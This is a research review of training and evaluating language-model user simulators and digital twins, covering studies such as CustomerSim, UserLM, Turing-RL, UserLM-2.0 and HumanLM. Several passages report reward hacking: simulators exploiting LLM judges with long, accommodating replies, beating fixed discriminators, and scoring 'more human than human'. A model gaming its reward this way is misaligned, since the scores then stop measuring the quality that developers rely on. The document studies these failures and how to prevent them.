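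The more active users browsed further, as intended, but they also accepted items that didn't match their taste. When half the recommended films were suitable, Agent4Rec's average satisfaction score was 3.2 for less active users and 7.4 for more active ones. When only one film in ten was suitable, the more active users still averaged 6.5. From these scores, a developer would have concluded that more active users with a bad recommender were twice as happy as less active users with a much better one.

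Real users show the opposite tendency. In the film data, those who rated more films gave lower ratings on average, with a rank correlation of −0.37. Among buyers of CDs the correlation was only −0.07, which is weak evidence. Both correlations compare different people, so they don't show what would happen if one person became more active. Still, neither dataset suggests that active users like everything. Kim and colleagues call the problem *trait interference*. The word "active" was meant to control when the simulated user stopped browsing, but it also changed what the user liked.

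### Simulators that ignore their own statements

A simulator can also fail in the opposite way, by declaring a preference and then acting against it. *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 360 invented shoppers and 468 products. Each shopper has dealbreakers as well as negotiable preferences. Crystal, for example, is 82 and wants slim-fitting jeans, but they must cost less than $50 and be machine-washable. The simulated shopper talks to a salesperson, played by GPT-5.2, and then either buys something or leaves.

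The researchers score the final decision as correct if the shopper buys a recommended product that meets the conditions, or buys nothing when the salesperson has recommended no such product. GPT-5.6 made the correct decision in 73.1% of conversations and Claude Opus 4.8 in 72.3%. Gemma 3, a small open model with four billion parameters, did so in 41.7%.

In one conversation, a shopper simulated by GPT-5.6 listed moisture-wicking fabric among the must-haves for a pair of sweatpants. The salesperson warned that none of the products was labelled moisture-wicking and suggested a viscose and nylon pair as the closest. The shopper bought it at once. The researchers say such leniency is frequent, but the score doesn't measure it separately, because it also counts shoppers who rejected suitable products. Some rejected them because the salesperson had sounded discouraging.

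Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested for the same weakness outside shopping. They asked simulated Americans to rate statements such as "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" from 1 to 5, then paired them to discuss the subject. A second model scored how much each pair agreed, also from 1 to 5. Pairs with similar ratings agreed more than pairs with different ratings, which is consistent with the simulators acting on their preferences. But even pairs with opposite ratings, 1 and 5, averaged about 3.6 for agreement, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Telling the simulators to take a firm position made little difference. Pairs who both strongly disliked something also agreed less than pairs who both strongly liked it.

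Mooney and colleagues estimate that opposed pairs should have scored about 1.8. This assumes that people with opposite views disagree as strongly as people with the same view agree, which is doubtful, since polite strangers can discuss soft drinks without arguing. The researchers had no human conversations for comparison, and their seven models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Still, politeness does not easily explain why the models almost never disagreed about taxes and immigration.

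Models follow a persona too closely in some studies and drift from it in others, probably because only some studies involve another speaker. A questionnaire gives the model only the persona to follow, whereas a conversation adds a speaker who wants something, and assistant models have learned to be agreeable. The simulated shopper who accepts the wrong trousers and the opponent of taxes who changes position after a few turns both give way to the person they are talking to. Real people also give way, but less uniformly and for their own reasons.

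Pruksachatkun and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning Gemma 3 on rewritten conversations about women's clothing and then applying reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended partly on whether the final decision was correct. The average score on the four kinds of product left out of training rose from 0.34 to 0.65. Fine-tuning alone reached 0.62, so the reinforcement learning added little. Prompting the model to write more like a human made its messages shorter and less formal, but its decisions got worse and its overall score fell from 0.42 to 0.25.

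But these decisions are judged only against the persona. The shoppers are invented, so there are no real purchases to compare with theirs. A simulator with a perfect score would never go five dollars over its budget, though people sometimes do. Training on this score could therefore produce a simulator that follows stated preferences more strictly than real shoppers do, a risk much like that of fitting a simulator to a judge's standards. Researchers would need to know how often real customers break their own conditions to decide how much leniency is too much.

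### Fitting simulators to observed choices

One solution is to base the simulator on what people have done, as Kim and colleagues did for recommender systems. They used each user's history to calculate how well the items in a typical session matched the user's five favourite categories, giving more weight to recent sessions. The simulator then compared each new page of recommendations with that standard before deciding whether to continue, and two poor pages in a row ended the session whatever the activity level. This unsurprisingly stopped most of the pointless browsing, since the prompt now contained a rule against it.

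The researchers also ran a harder test, checking whether the simulated choices could improve a real recommender. They trained one on these choices and scored it from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked items that real users later chose. Compared with training on choices from the unmodified simulators, the new method, which draws on past choices, raised the score in every case, but only by 0.0005 to 0.025.

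Manning and Horton used observed choices to decide which descriptions of people to put in the prompt. They started with the 11–20 game, which rewards a player for naming a number exactly one below the opponent's. With no special instructions, GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of attempts. Of 108 students who played the game in an earlier study, nearly three quarters chose 17, 18 or 19, and the rest were spread over the other numbers.

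A theory called *level-k* reasoning offers an explanation. A level-0 player takes the safe 20. A level-1 player expects that and names 19, a level-2 player expects 19 and names 18, and so on. The researchers wrote ten prompts, most of them describing some range of levels, and recorded the choices that GPT-4o made under each. They then looked for the mixture of prompts that came closest to the students' choices:

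$$\min_{w}\; d\Big(P,\; \sum_{\theta} w_\theta \hat{P}_\theta\Big) \quad \text{with } w_\theta \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_\theta w_\theta = 1$$

Here *P* is the distribution of human choices, $\hat{P}_\theta$ is the distribution the model produces under prompt *θ*, *w* is the share of simulated players who get that prompt, and *d* is a distance measure. In the best mixture, 47% of the players varied between levels 1 and 3, 34% varied between levels 0 and 5, and most of the others picked low numbers at random. The researchers supplied the theory and derived the shares from the choices of the students, who had not described themselves in these terms.

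To check for overfitting, Manning and Horton tried the mixture on two variants of the game with different payoffs, which people play differently. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and grows when the model gives little probability to things people often do. The mixture cut the error from 0.93 to 0.15 in one variant and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the other. They also fitted some deliberately silly sets of prompts. Ten players, each told to "always pick" a fixed number, matched people's choices in the original game perfectly but did worse on both variants than GPT-4o with no instructions. A set of historical figures couldn't match even the original game, and the best fit made 89% of the players Julius Caesar.

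The largest test used games that nobody had played before. The researchers defined 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for winning it. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each, months after the simulated players were ready. On average, the simulated players gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without instructions. They also beat two standard theories, with 1.48 times as much probability as a model of limited reasoning and 1.38 times as much as game-theoretic equilibrium. Because the games were a random sample, the result should hold for all 883,320.

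This is good evidence that a few observed choices, combined with a sound theory, can predict behaviour in new situations. It doesn't yet help with digital twins, because the mixture predicts that about half of the players will reason one to three steps ahead but doesn't identify them. A researcher would need a particular person's choices in similar games to place that person in the mixture. The method also depends on having a theory of the subject. Economists have several for strategic games, but Flemings and Annavaram found that prompts based on theories of privacy made no difference. However, the two researchers did not fit a mixture of such prompts to people's answers. A mixture of users who read every notice, users who accept every default and users who refuse on principle might do better than one theory applied to everybody.

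### Whether choices reveal preferences

Economists have long argued about whether to trust what people say or what they choose. Some favour choices, or *revealed preferences*, because people have to spend money to buy something but not to say they want it. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on choices in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. People fail to wear seatbelts even though they believe life is priceless. They give in to temptation, overlook things and put too much weight on the present. Economists also infer the value of a longer life from the higher wages in dangerous jobs, but the workers who take those jobs have unusual preferences, and people are bad at judging small risks. On this view, a simulator fitted to observed choices will reproduce people's mistakes along with their preferences.

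The researchers' own experiment shows how much error there can be in a choice. They gave about 3,000 Americans pairs of short life stories, which differed in income, length of life, working conditions and much else, and asked which life each person would prefer. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. If people choose at random in a share *q* of cases and follow a fixed preference in the rest, the correlation between the two occasions is (1 − *q*)². The observed correlation was 0.49, so *q* is about 0.30. On this assumption, nearly a third of the choices contained no information about what the person wanted.

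GPT-5.4's predictions correlated with a person's choices at 0.33, compared with 0.22 for another person's choices. The model could have this advantage without distinguishing between individuals, because it answered more consistently than people do and was a good guide to the typical American. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it picked the majority's true preference in 86% of cases. Adding each person's demographics and answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and long life did not meaningfully improve the predictions.

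That last result complicates the usual account of why people's words and actions differ. Their stated attitudes did little to help the model predict their choices, even though the choices were hypothetical and nobody had to pay for a longer life, resist a temptation or decide in a hurry. Weak self-control can't be the reason. It seems more likely that general attitudes are too vague to settle a particular case, or that the model failed to apply them correctly. For example, someone who says that health matters more than money still has to choose between two lives that differ in a dozen other ways.

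Whether a simulator should copy people's mistakes depends on its purpose. A road-safety agency that wants to know how many drivers will wear seatbelts needs simulated drivers who forget them as often as real ones do. For a program choosing a car on a driver's behalf, the driver's belief that life is priceless is a better guide than their failure to wear a seatbelt.

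## Training simulators on messages that real users wrote

Messages that people type to chatbots record their behaviour, just as purchases do. They include the typing errors, missing details and sudden changes of subject that people leave out when they describe themselves. Several groups have used large collections of these messages to train simulators. It is hard to decide how to reward a simulated message, because a person could have written many different things at the same point in a conversation.

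### Learning the user's side

Developers usually train an assistant to reproduce the assistant's half of example conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* describes UserLM, a Microsoft model trained to reproduce the user's half. The training data came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations with users in 192 countries. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 384,336 conversations in English. They put all of each user's conversations in either the training set or the test set, so they tested the model on users who weren't in its training data.

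The training is ordinary SFT. A conversation with three user messages gives four examples. In three, the model learns to write the user's next message from everything before it. In the fourth, it learns to produce a special marker that ends the conversation, because real users typically just stop replying.

A model trained only in this way would write like a user, but there would be no way to choose what it asked about. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted and trained UserLM with this summary, the *intent*, in the prompt. The intent has to be fairly vague, because a simulator given every detail of the task just repeats them.

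To measure what the intent adds, the researchers used *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts real text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here *x* is a token, which is a word or part of a word, and *N* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations with chatbots, the eight-billion-parameter version of UserLM had a perplexity of 14.9 without the intent and 7.4 with it. The base model it started from had a perplexity of 90.0 without the intent and 40.9 with it. Models trained without intents also predicted better when given one in the test, but models trained with intents gained more.

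UserLM also resembled real users in ways that GPT-4o did not, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o to spread its request over several messages, keep them short and make occasional typing errors.

| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words shared with the intent | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Human-written, according to an AI detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |

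In another test, the simulated user asked a quiz question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in 39% of cases, compared with 94% for UserLM. In the other cases, GPT-4o tried to answer its own question.

With GPT-4o as the assistant, 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks were solved when GPT-4o also played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic, but some of the drop may come from UserLM straying from the task. It conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements, such as a name for the function. Measuring how much of the drop comes from such straying and how much from realistic vagueness would require a comparison with real people attempting the same tasks.

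Training on users' messages has since become a first step in longer procedures. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, starts with this training, then adds people's own accounts of their thoughts, and then uses reinforcement learning.

### Three ways to reward a reply

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Turing-RL, a simulator that imitates particular users, whereas UserLM imitates users in general. Turing-RL receives a few of a person's earlier conversations, a short persona that another model has written from those conversations, and the current conversation. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on real replies, each preceded by model-written reasoning about what could have led the person to write it. They then trained it with GRPO, using four attempts at each reply.

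One item from their tests shows why these attempts are hard to reward. A chatbot has just described unrest in Israel and the government's response. One candidate reply is a question about why the government is deploying more security forces if they aren't working, and the other is about how long a war would last. A real user wrote one and a model wrote the other, but the user could plausibly have sent either. Suppose the real user asked about the security forces and the simulator generated the question about the war.

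A *similarity reward*, which the researchers adapted from another simulator, HumanLM, gives the simulator a low score. An LLM judge lists the main points of the real reply and scores from 0 to 1 how well the simulated reply covers them. The question about the war covers none of them, so it counts as a failure even if this user might well have asked it.

A *log-probability reward* doesn't grade the simulated reply at all. The model first writes some reasoning, *z*, and the reward depends on how probable the real reply, *y*\*, is after that reasoning:

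$$r_{\text{log}} = \frac{\log p(y_\star \mid z, u, x)}{N}$$

Here *x* is the current conversation, *u* is the information about the user, and *N* is the number of tokens in the real reply. Reasoning that describes the user as sceptical of the government would receive a higher reward than reasoning that describes the user as bored, because it would make the question about security forces more probable. The method comes from *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026).

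Wang and colleagues' own *Turing reward* asks whether a judge can tell which reply is real. An LLM judge reads the person's earlier messages, the current conversation and both replies in random order. It then gives a score *s* from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The question about the war can score well here if it sounds like something this person would ask. The score becomes a reward as follows:

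$$r_{\text{Turing}} = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A judge that can't tell the replies apart gives a 4, which is worth 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 are all worth 0.67. The value is capped because a simulator should resemble the person, and a reply that seems far more human than a real one suggests *reward hacking*, or earning a high score without the quality the score is supposed to measure. Wang and colleagues saw this in early experiments.

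Suppose four replies score 3, 4, 5 and 7. The cap lowers the 7 to a 5, so the GRPO advantages are about −1.5, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, and training encourages the last two replies equally. Without the cap, the advantages would be about −1.2, −0.5, 0.2 and 1.5, and the model would learn mostly from the reply with the suspiciously high score. The cap doesn't remove the problem completely. A 5 is still rewarded more than a 4, so a simulator gains by seeming slightly more human than the person it imitates.

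The training also kept one kind of matching by subtracting points from replies much shorter or longer than the real one, probably because length is among the easiest things for a model to exploit.

### What a win rate above one half means

Wang and colleagues tested the rewards on two kinds of writing. For chat, they used PRISM, whose 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, and held out 128 people for testing. For Reddit, they used comments by 1,282 people on 14 forums and held out two whole forums for testing. They then recruited 360 raters online. Each rater read the message histories of ten users and, for each user, chose which of two replies the user had written. Each combination of model and data received 600 judgments.

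The table gives the *win rate*, the share of judgments in which the rater chose the simulated reply, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.49 ± 0.061 | 0.41 ± 0.045 |
| SFT, then similarity reward | 0.50 ± 0.055 | 0.52 ± 0.049 |
| SFT, then Turing reward | 0.57 ± 0.050 | 0.50 ± 0.051 |

On chat, Turing-RL did significantly better than both SFT alone (*p* = 0.044) and the similarity reward (*p* = 0.022). On Reddit, it did significantly better than SFT alone (*p* = 0.0095) but did not differ significantly from the similarity reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that training a simulator to be indistinguishable from the user works better than training it to match the user's reply.

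The chat results support this less well than they seem to. If the simulator is meant to resemble real users, the best possible win rate is 0.5. SFT alone had already reached 0.49, and training with the Turing reward pushed the rate above 0.5. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the test's own logic, a machine should never outperform people, and that if one does, the experiment is at fault. This has also happened with simulations of people in general. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) report that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. As Kang and colleagues noted, such judges can tell model and human apart but attach the wrong label.

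One of Wang and colleagues' examples suggests how a simulator's message can be rated above the real user's. The user abruptly changed the subject, while every model continued from the chatbot's last answer. Raters who barely know the user may prefer the reply that fits the conversation better, and a simulator trained to satisfy such a judge could learn to leave out the unexpected turns that real people take. On Reddit, SFT alone fell clearly short of 0.5, so the improvement to 0.50 is better evidence that the simulator became more like real users, but the similarity reward also reached 0.50.

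A win rate of exactly 0.5 doesn't prove that a simulator is a good copy. Careless raters could produce it by guessing, and so could a simulator whose replies always won for half of the users and always lost for the other half. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the LLM judge used for evaluation, identified the real reply more accurately than the majority of raters in most conditions, so the simulated replies contained clues that people missed. The Reddit task was particularly demanding because raters had to read about 1,700 words for each question.

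It is also unclear how much Turing-RL learned about individuals. Its scores from the LLM judge hardly changed whether it received only the persona, only the earlier messages, or both. The persona mainly lists habits such as typical length, punctuation and recurring complaints, so imitating someone's manner well may be enough to score well. The content of a reply is much harder to predict. In the same experiment, a version of Turing-RL scored 4.7 out of 100 on chat for similarity to the person's actual reply. That supports the researchers' case against requiring simulated replies to match real ones, but it also means the simulator is poor at predicting anyone's next message.

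### Rewards that a simulator can exploit

The log-probability reward did worst of the three when Wang and colleagues evaluated them with an LLM judge, and they left it out of their test with human raters. Gandhi and colleagues, however, had found it to be the best. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and compared log-probability as a reward with an LLM judge's scores for similarity and completeness. Two people then judged whether a real or a simulated reply was more natural and appropriate in 100 cases.

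| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| LLM judge, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| LLM judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the replies became less like what a person would say. They grew long and accommodating, with many affirmations and extra details, which made them more likely to include whatever the judge might reward. Reasoning made this worse by helping the model exploit the judge.

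Log-probability is harder to exploit because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reply. The full method rests on an inequality:

$$\log p(y_\star \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y_\star \mid x, z)\big]$$

The left side measures how well the model predicts the real reply, averaged over all the reasoning it might have written. That average is difficult to optimise directly, so Gandhi and colleagues raise the right side, which can never exceed the left. Training does this by making helpful reasoning more likely and by making the real reply more likely given the reasoning.

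Wang and colleagues dropped the second part because training was more stable without it, so their comparison is not a fair test of Gandhi and colleagues' method. The earlier failure of the LLM judge is also weak evidence against Wang and colleagues' similarity reward, because they used a far larger judge and a penalty for length. In both studies, SFT came close to 50% on conversation, which left reinforcement learning little room to improve on ordinary chat.

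It has more to offer when the simulated user must also complete a task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, built UserLM-2.0 to fix the first UserLM's habit of losing track. After SFT on WildChat, the model held whole conversations with an assistant and received this reward for each:

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

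Quality is 0 if the simulator repeats itself, copies the intent or starts acting as the assistant, and a score of 0 cancels everything else. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator has conveyed. An LLM judge checks it against a detailed list, while the simulator sees only a vaguer version, so that copying its instructions earns little. Termination rewards ending the conversation once every requirement has come up and penalises ending it earlier.

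The naturalness reward comes from a *discriminator*, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. The simulator receives the reward if the discriminator gives its messages at least a one-half probability of being real. If the discriminator stays fixed, the simulator soon learns to exploit it. In early experiments, this took 75 training steps and resulted in longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its new examples came from the latest conversations and half from earlier ones, so earlier exploits didn't start working again.

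They tested the result on 2,000 intents. A conversation was *valid* if it passed the quality check, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the requirements and fooled at least one of three detectors.

| Naturalness reward | Fooled a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, SFT only | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| None, other rewards kept | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| LLM judge scoring from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
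| LLM judge comparing with the real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Discriminator trained once | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |

The best simulator from other researchers reached 14.1%, GPT-5.6-Sol instructed to act as a user reached 6.7%, and real conversations reached 80.2%. Simulators did worse on complicated tasks. When a task had seven requirements, only 12.6% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with less than 1% for every earlier simulator.

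Most of the gain came from staying on task. Fooling one detector out of three is a lenient standard, and reinforcement learning made the simulator easier to tell from a person on two of the three. A detector trained specifically to recognise each simulator put the average probability that the user was real at 25.3% after SFT but only 9.4% after reinforcement learning, compared with 96.4% for real users. A general detector's score also fell, from 50.7% to 36.1%, and only a commercial AI detector's score rose. UserLM-2.0 is still much more useful than its predecessor for simulating a task.

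The table also presents a problem for Turing-RL. Gul and colleagues' second LLM judge compared real and simulated text much as Wang and colleagues' did, yet the resulting simulator was less natural than one trained with no naturalness reward. Turing-RL may have avoided this because it used a cap and a length penalty, and because its judge saw the person's earlier messages. The difference could also come from the tests. Raters see one reply at a time, whereas a trained detector learns from thousands and can detect that a simulator always writes in the same style, even if each reply is plausible. Training such a detector on Turing-RL's replies would help settle the question.

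### Strangers and friends as judges

Wang and colleagues' raters had only a few conversations from which to learn how somebody writes, while a friend has years of them. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared friends and strangers as judges, using one volunteer's 72,652 private messages from about ten years. The judges were seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years and five strangers who had read a short profile. They ranked six replies to each of 60 questions, one real and five simulated, by how likely each was to be the volunteer's.

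The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any other. The strangers significantly preferred one simulator's replies to the volunteer's own. If Guo and colleagues had asked only strangers, they would have concluded that the imitation had succeeded.

The simulators used the messages through fine-tuning, *retrieval*, or both. Fine-tuning used LoRA, a technique that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In retrieval, a program searched the archive for messages related to the question and put them in the prompt. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and informal phrasing matter, and retrieval helped most with questions about opinions and preferences. The friends preferred a combination of the two to fine-tuning alone in 61% of comparisons and to retrieval alone in 69%.

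This makes sense because every message used for fine-tuning contains the volunteer's phrasing, but a particular opinion may appear in only one. Retrieval can find that message but doesn't change how the model writes. Finding a specific detail also doesn't guarantee that the model will get the opinion right. For a question about favourite films, retrieval alone produced action and fantasy, with *The Lord of the Rings* as an example, while the combined method produced science fiction and *Interstellar*.

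In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built simulators of 12 people. In three-minute chats, 114 participants who knew these people had to decide whether they were talking to the person or to an AI. A small Llama model, fine-tuned on the person's messages and given a memory of past events, passed as the person in 44% of conversations. The best model that relied on prompting, a 2024 version of Claude, passed in 25%. The real people passed in only 71%, so that is the target for a simulator here, rather than 50%.

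Adding the memory to the fine-tuned model raised its pass rate only from 42% to 44%, well within the margin of error. The ratings hint at the same pattern that Guo and colleagues found. The memory raised the average humanness rating from 3.50 to 4.17 out of 7 on personal subjects, such as a favourite holiday, but lowered it from 3.48 to 3.19 on general subjects, such as pineapple on pizza. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty in the ratings.

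Friends also make mistakes, and *Who are you?* measures how often. In its Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with a friend and with someone imitating that friend. All three know one another, and they discuss an invented problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. When all the players were human, judges identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than guessing.

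The researchers then built a simulator of one member of their team. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, with retrieval from 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography, but no fine-tuning. The judges were his friends, who didn't know that an AI was involved. They picked the simulator over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked him over the simulator in 13 of 20. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from chance. In the second test he was holding two conversations at once, which may have made his replies less typical of him.

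The friends' observations are more informative than the score. The simulator exaggerated the man's style, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One friend called it incompetent and became suspicious when it never responded, because the real man would have pushed back. Strangers could have spotted the repetition but would not have known that he normally argues.

The right judge therefore depends on what the simulator is for. Strangers are adequate judges of a simulated generic chatbot user, provided that a trained detector also checks for repeated patterns. A digital twin needs judges who know the person, and enough of them to make up for their errors.

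### Talking like a person and judging like one

A twin may also have to make decisions for its owner, and tests of its writing don't show whether it would make the right ones. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* examines this using recorded video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they had liked each other from 1 to 7. The researchers chose 355 calls between 710 different people and built a twin of each person from that person's other calls. The twins of each pair then held four text conversations and rated how much they liked each other after each one.

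The twins' ratings correlated at 0.277 with how much the real pairs had liked each other. When the same model read the transcript of the real call instead, the correlation was 0.321, so the simulated meeting gave the model most of the predictive information that a real one did. The correlation disappeared when the ratings were based on another pair's simulated conversation, which shows that they depended on the conversation.

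The researchers then tried to make the twins sound more like the people they imitate, by fine-tuning a shared LoRA on people's speech and by adjusting the model's internal activity separately for each person. This brought no improvement in the test they had planned in advance. In a second, exploratory round, it lowered the correlation by 0.183 (confidence interval 0.066 to 0.294), probably because the changes damaged the conversation. Twins with the LoRA repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls, compared with 6% for the ordinary twins and none for real people. Because both methods failed, it is still unknown whether a convincing voice would help.

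The ordinary twins talked well enough but were poor at judging. Even after reading the real call, their ratings averaged 4.3 to 4.5, while people's averaged 6.0. They identified which of the two people had liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of pairs, which could be chance.

Telling each twin the average rating its owner had given in other calls raised the mean to 5.71, but the twins relied too heavily on that number. When they were given another person's average, the correlation between their ratings and their owners' fell from 0.284 to 0.005. This resembles overfitting to stated preferences, except that the prompt contained a summary of past judgments instead of a stated attitude.

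A simple statistical model used the same information better. The researchers fitted it to 574 other real calls, using each person's questionnaire, their past ratings and their twin's answers to seven questions about the call, such as whether the twin had felt liked. Adding the twin's answers raised the correlation with people's own ratings from 0.204 to 0.260, although the confidence interval for the gain just included zero. When the researchers applied the model to the twins' simulated meetings, it was also better than questionnaires and past ratings alone at predicting how much a pair would like each other, but no better at predicting which of the two would like the other more. From only one to three past ratings per person, the model could learn how generously someone usually rates others, but little about what kind of company they enjoy.

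## Simulators that put the user's thoughts into words

People often keep their opinion of a conversation to themselves. Suppose two people ask a chatbot for help with a browser extension, get a poor answer and type "try something different". One thinks the chatbot misunderstood the question, while the other found the answer acceptable and wants an alternative to compare it with. If the chatbot then offers a new solution based on the same misunderstanding, the first person will probably complain and the second may thank it. Their messages are identical until then, so a simulator trained only on messages can't determine which of them it is imitating.

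Some researchers train simulators to write a *latent state* before each reply. This text describes what the simulated person thinks or feels, and the other speaker never sees it. In Kang's formula, a base model's next message is an average over many possible speakers, and a latent state commits the simulator to one of them. Researchers can also reward the latent state, which is more specific than a whole reply, although a fluent account of someone's thoughts can still be wrong.

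### Six kinds of state

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HUMANLM* that a single score for a reply provides too little information for training. For example, a real comment on a wildfire might express sympathy for the victims, opposition to a policy and sarcasm. One simulated comment might get the sympathy right but the opinion wrong, while another gets the opinion right but shows no sympathy. If both earn the same reward, GRPO can't favour either, even though each contains something worth keeping.

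Their simulator, HumanLM, practises six kinds of state separately.

| State | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | Loyalty is earned, not owed |
| Goal | What the reply is meant to achieve | To offer support to the poster |
| Value | What ought to matter | Fairness matters more than efficiency |
| Stance | Agreement or disagreement with something specific | Somewhat disagrees with a carbon tax |
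| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | Mild irritation about the government's actions |
| Communication | How the person builds the message | Blunt, with little explanation |

One category can't always be inferred from a neighbouring one. Someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real, and one person who opposes a policy may be outraged while another is worried.

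An LLM judge scores each state against the person's real reply. It picks out *K* key points of the real reply, between one and three, that concern the kind of state in question. It gives each a match *m* from 0 to 1, then subtracts a penalty *P* for unsupported or contradictory additions:

$$r = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} m_i - P\Big)$$

Suppose the real comment opposes a policy and blames the government for a slow rescue. A simulated stance that mentions only mild disagreement with the policy might get 0.7 for the first point and 0 for the second, an average of 0.35. If it also invents an opinion about taxes, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the reward to 0.25.

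The judge scores four attempts side by side. Wu and colleagues found scoring them separately too crude, because a judge might give full marks to both "direct, without explanation" and "directly mock politicians with sarcasm", although the second describes the comment much better.

Training starts from Qwen3-8B. The model receives something to respond to, such as a news report, and a persona that another model has summarised from up to 20 of the user's earlier replies. In some training tasks it writes only states of one randomly chosen kind. In others it reasons and then writes a full reply, which the judge scores in the same way. GRPO uses the rewards from both tasks to update the same weights. In tests, the model only has to produce the reasoning and the reply. It isn't required to use the states it was trained to write, but the examples that Wu and colleagues print do contain them. In one,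 the reasoning mentions support for the poster, respect for personal boundaries and a concise, firm tone, and the reply shows all of these.

### How well HumanLM predicts replies

To test HumanLM, the researchers assembled Humanual, a collection of 216,000 replies by 26,000 people. It contains comments on BBC and CNN videos, Amazon book reviews, opinions on Reddit users' personal dilemmas, responses to political blogs, messages to ChatGPT, and emails from the energy company Enron. A judge other than the one used in training compared each simulated reply with the real one. The table gives the average score out of 100 for models that all started from Qwen3-8B.

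| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| None, with reasoning | 8.4 |
| SFT on real replies | 6.5 |
| SFT on real replies, with thoughts written by GPT-5-mini | 8.6 |
| GRPO, rewarding only the reply | 10.3 |
| GRPO, rewarding only the reply, with reasoning | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

HumanLM did best on all six collections. Its lead over the strongest alternative averaged 16.3%, ranging from 4.3% on messages to ChatGPT to 36.0% on book reviews. All the scores are low because a person could reasonably have written many other replies. Wang and colleagues objected to rewarding similarity for the same reason.

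SFT made the model worse on this measure, although SFT came close to fooling human raters in Wang and colleagues' study. Wu and colleagues report that the SFT model's replies matched users' tone well but were too long and often took the opposite side.

HumanLM and the GRPO models had the same reward for replies, so HumanLM's lead suggests that practising states helped, though it is less clear that better states were the reason. The judge also scored the replies on each of the six kinds of state. On book reviews, where HumanLM's lead was largest, its average for states was 29.5, almost the same as the 29.4 for GRPO with reasoning. On messages to ChatGPT, HumanLM averaged 10.8, below the 11.4 for GRPO without reasoning. The replies may have improved partly for other reasons, such as containing fewer irrelevant points.

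Wu and colleagues also had 111 people answer questions about their values and way of communicating, then write a reply of at least 40 words to a Reddit post about a personal dilemma. Participants then rated three simulated versions of their reply from 1 to 10 for similarity to what they had written. HumanLM's version averaged 6.5 and got the highest rating from 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9% for GRPO with reasoning. Both differences in ratings were statistically significant. The paper gives the share of participants who found HumanLM's reply at least mostly similar as 55.9% in one place and 68.6% in another.

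The participants also described the stance, emotion, belief, value, goal and communication style behind their own replies. Wu and colleagues don't report whether HumanLM's states matched these descriptions. That comparison would have been the most direct test of their idea, because participants know things about their reasons that a judge can't tell from the reply.

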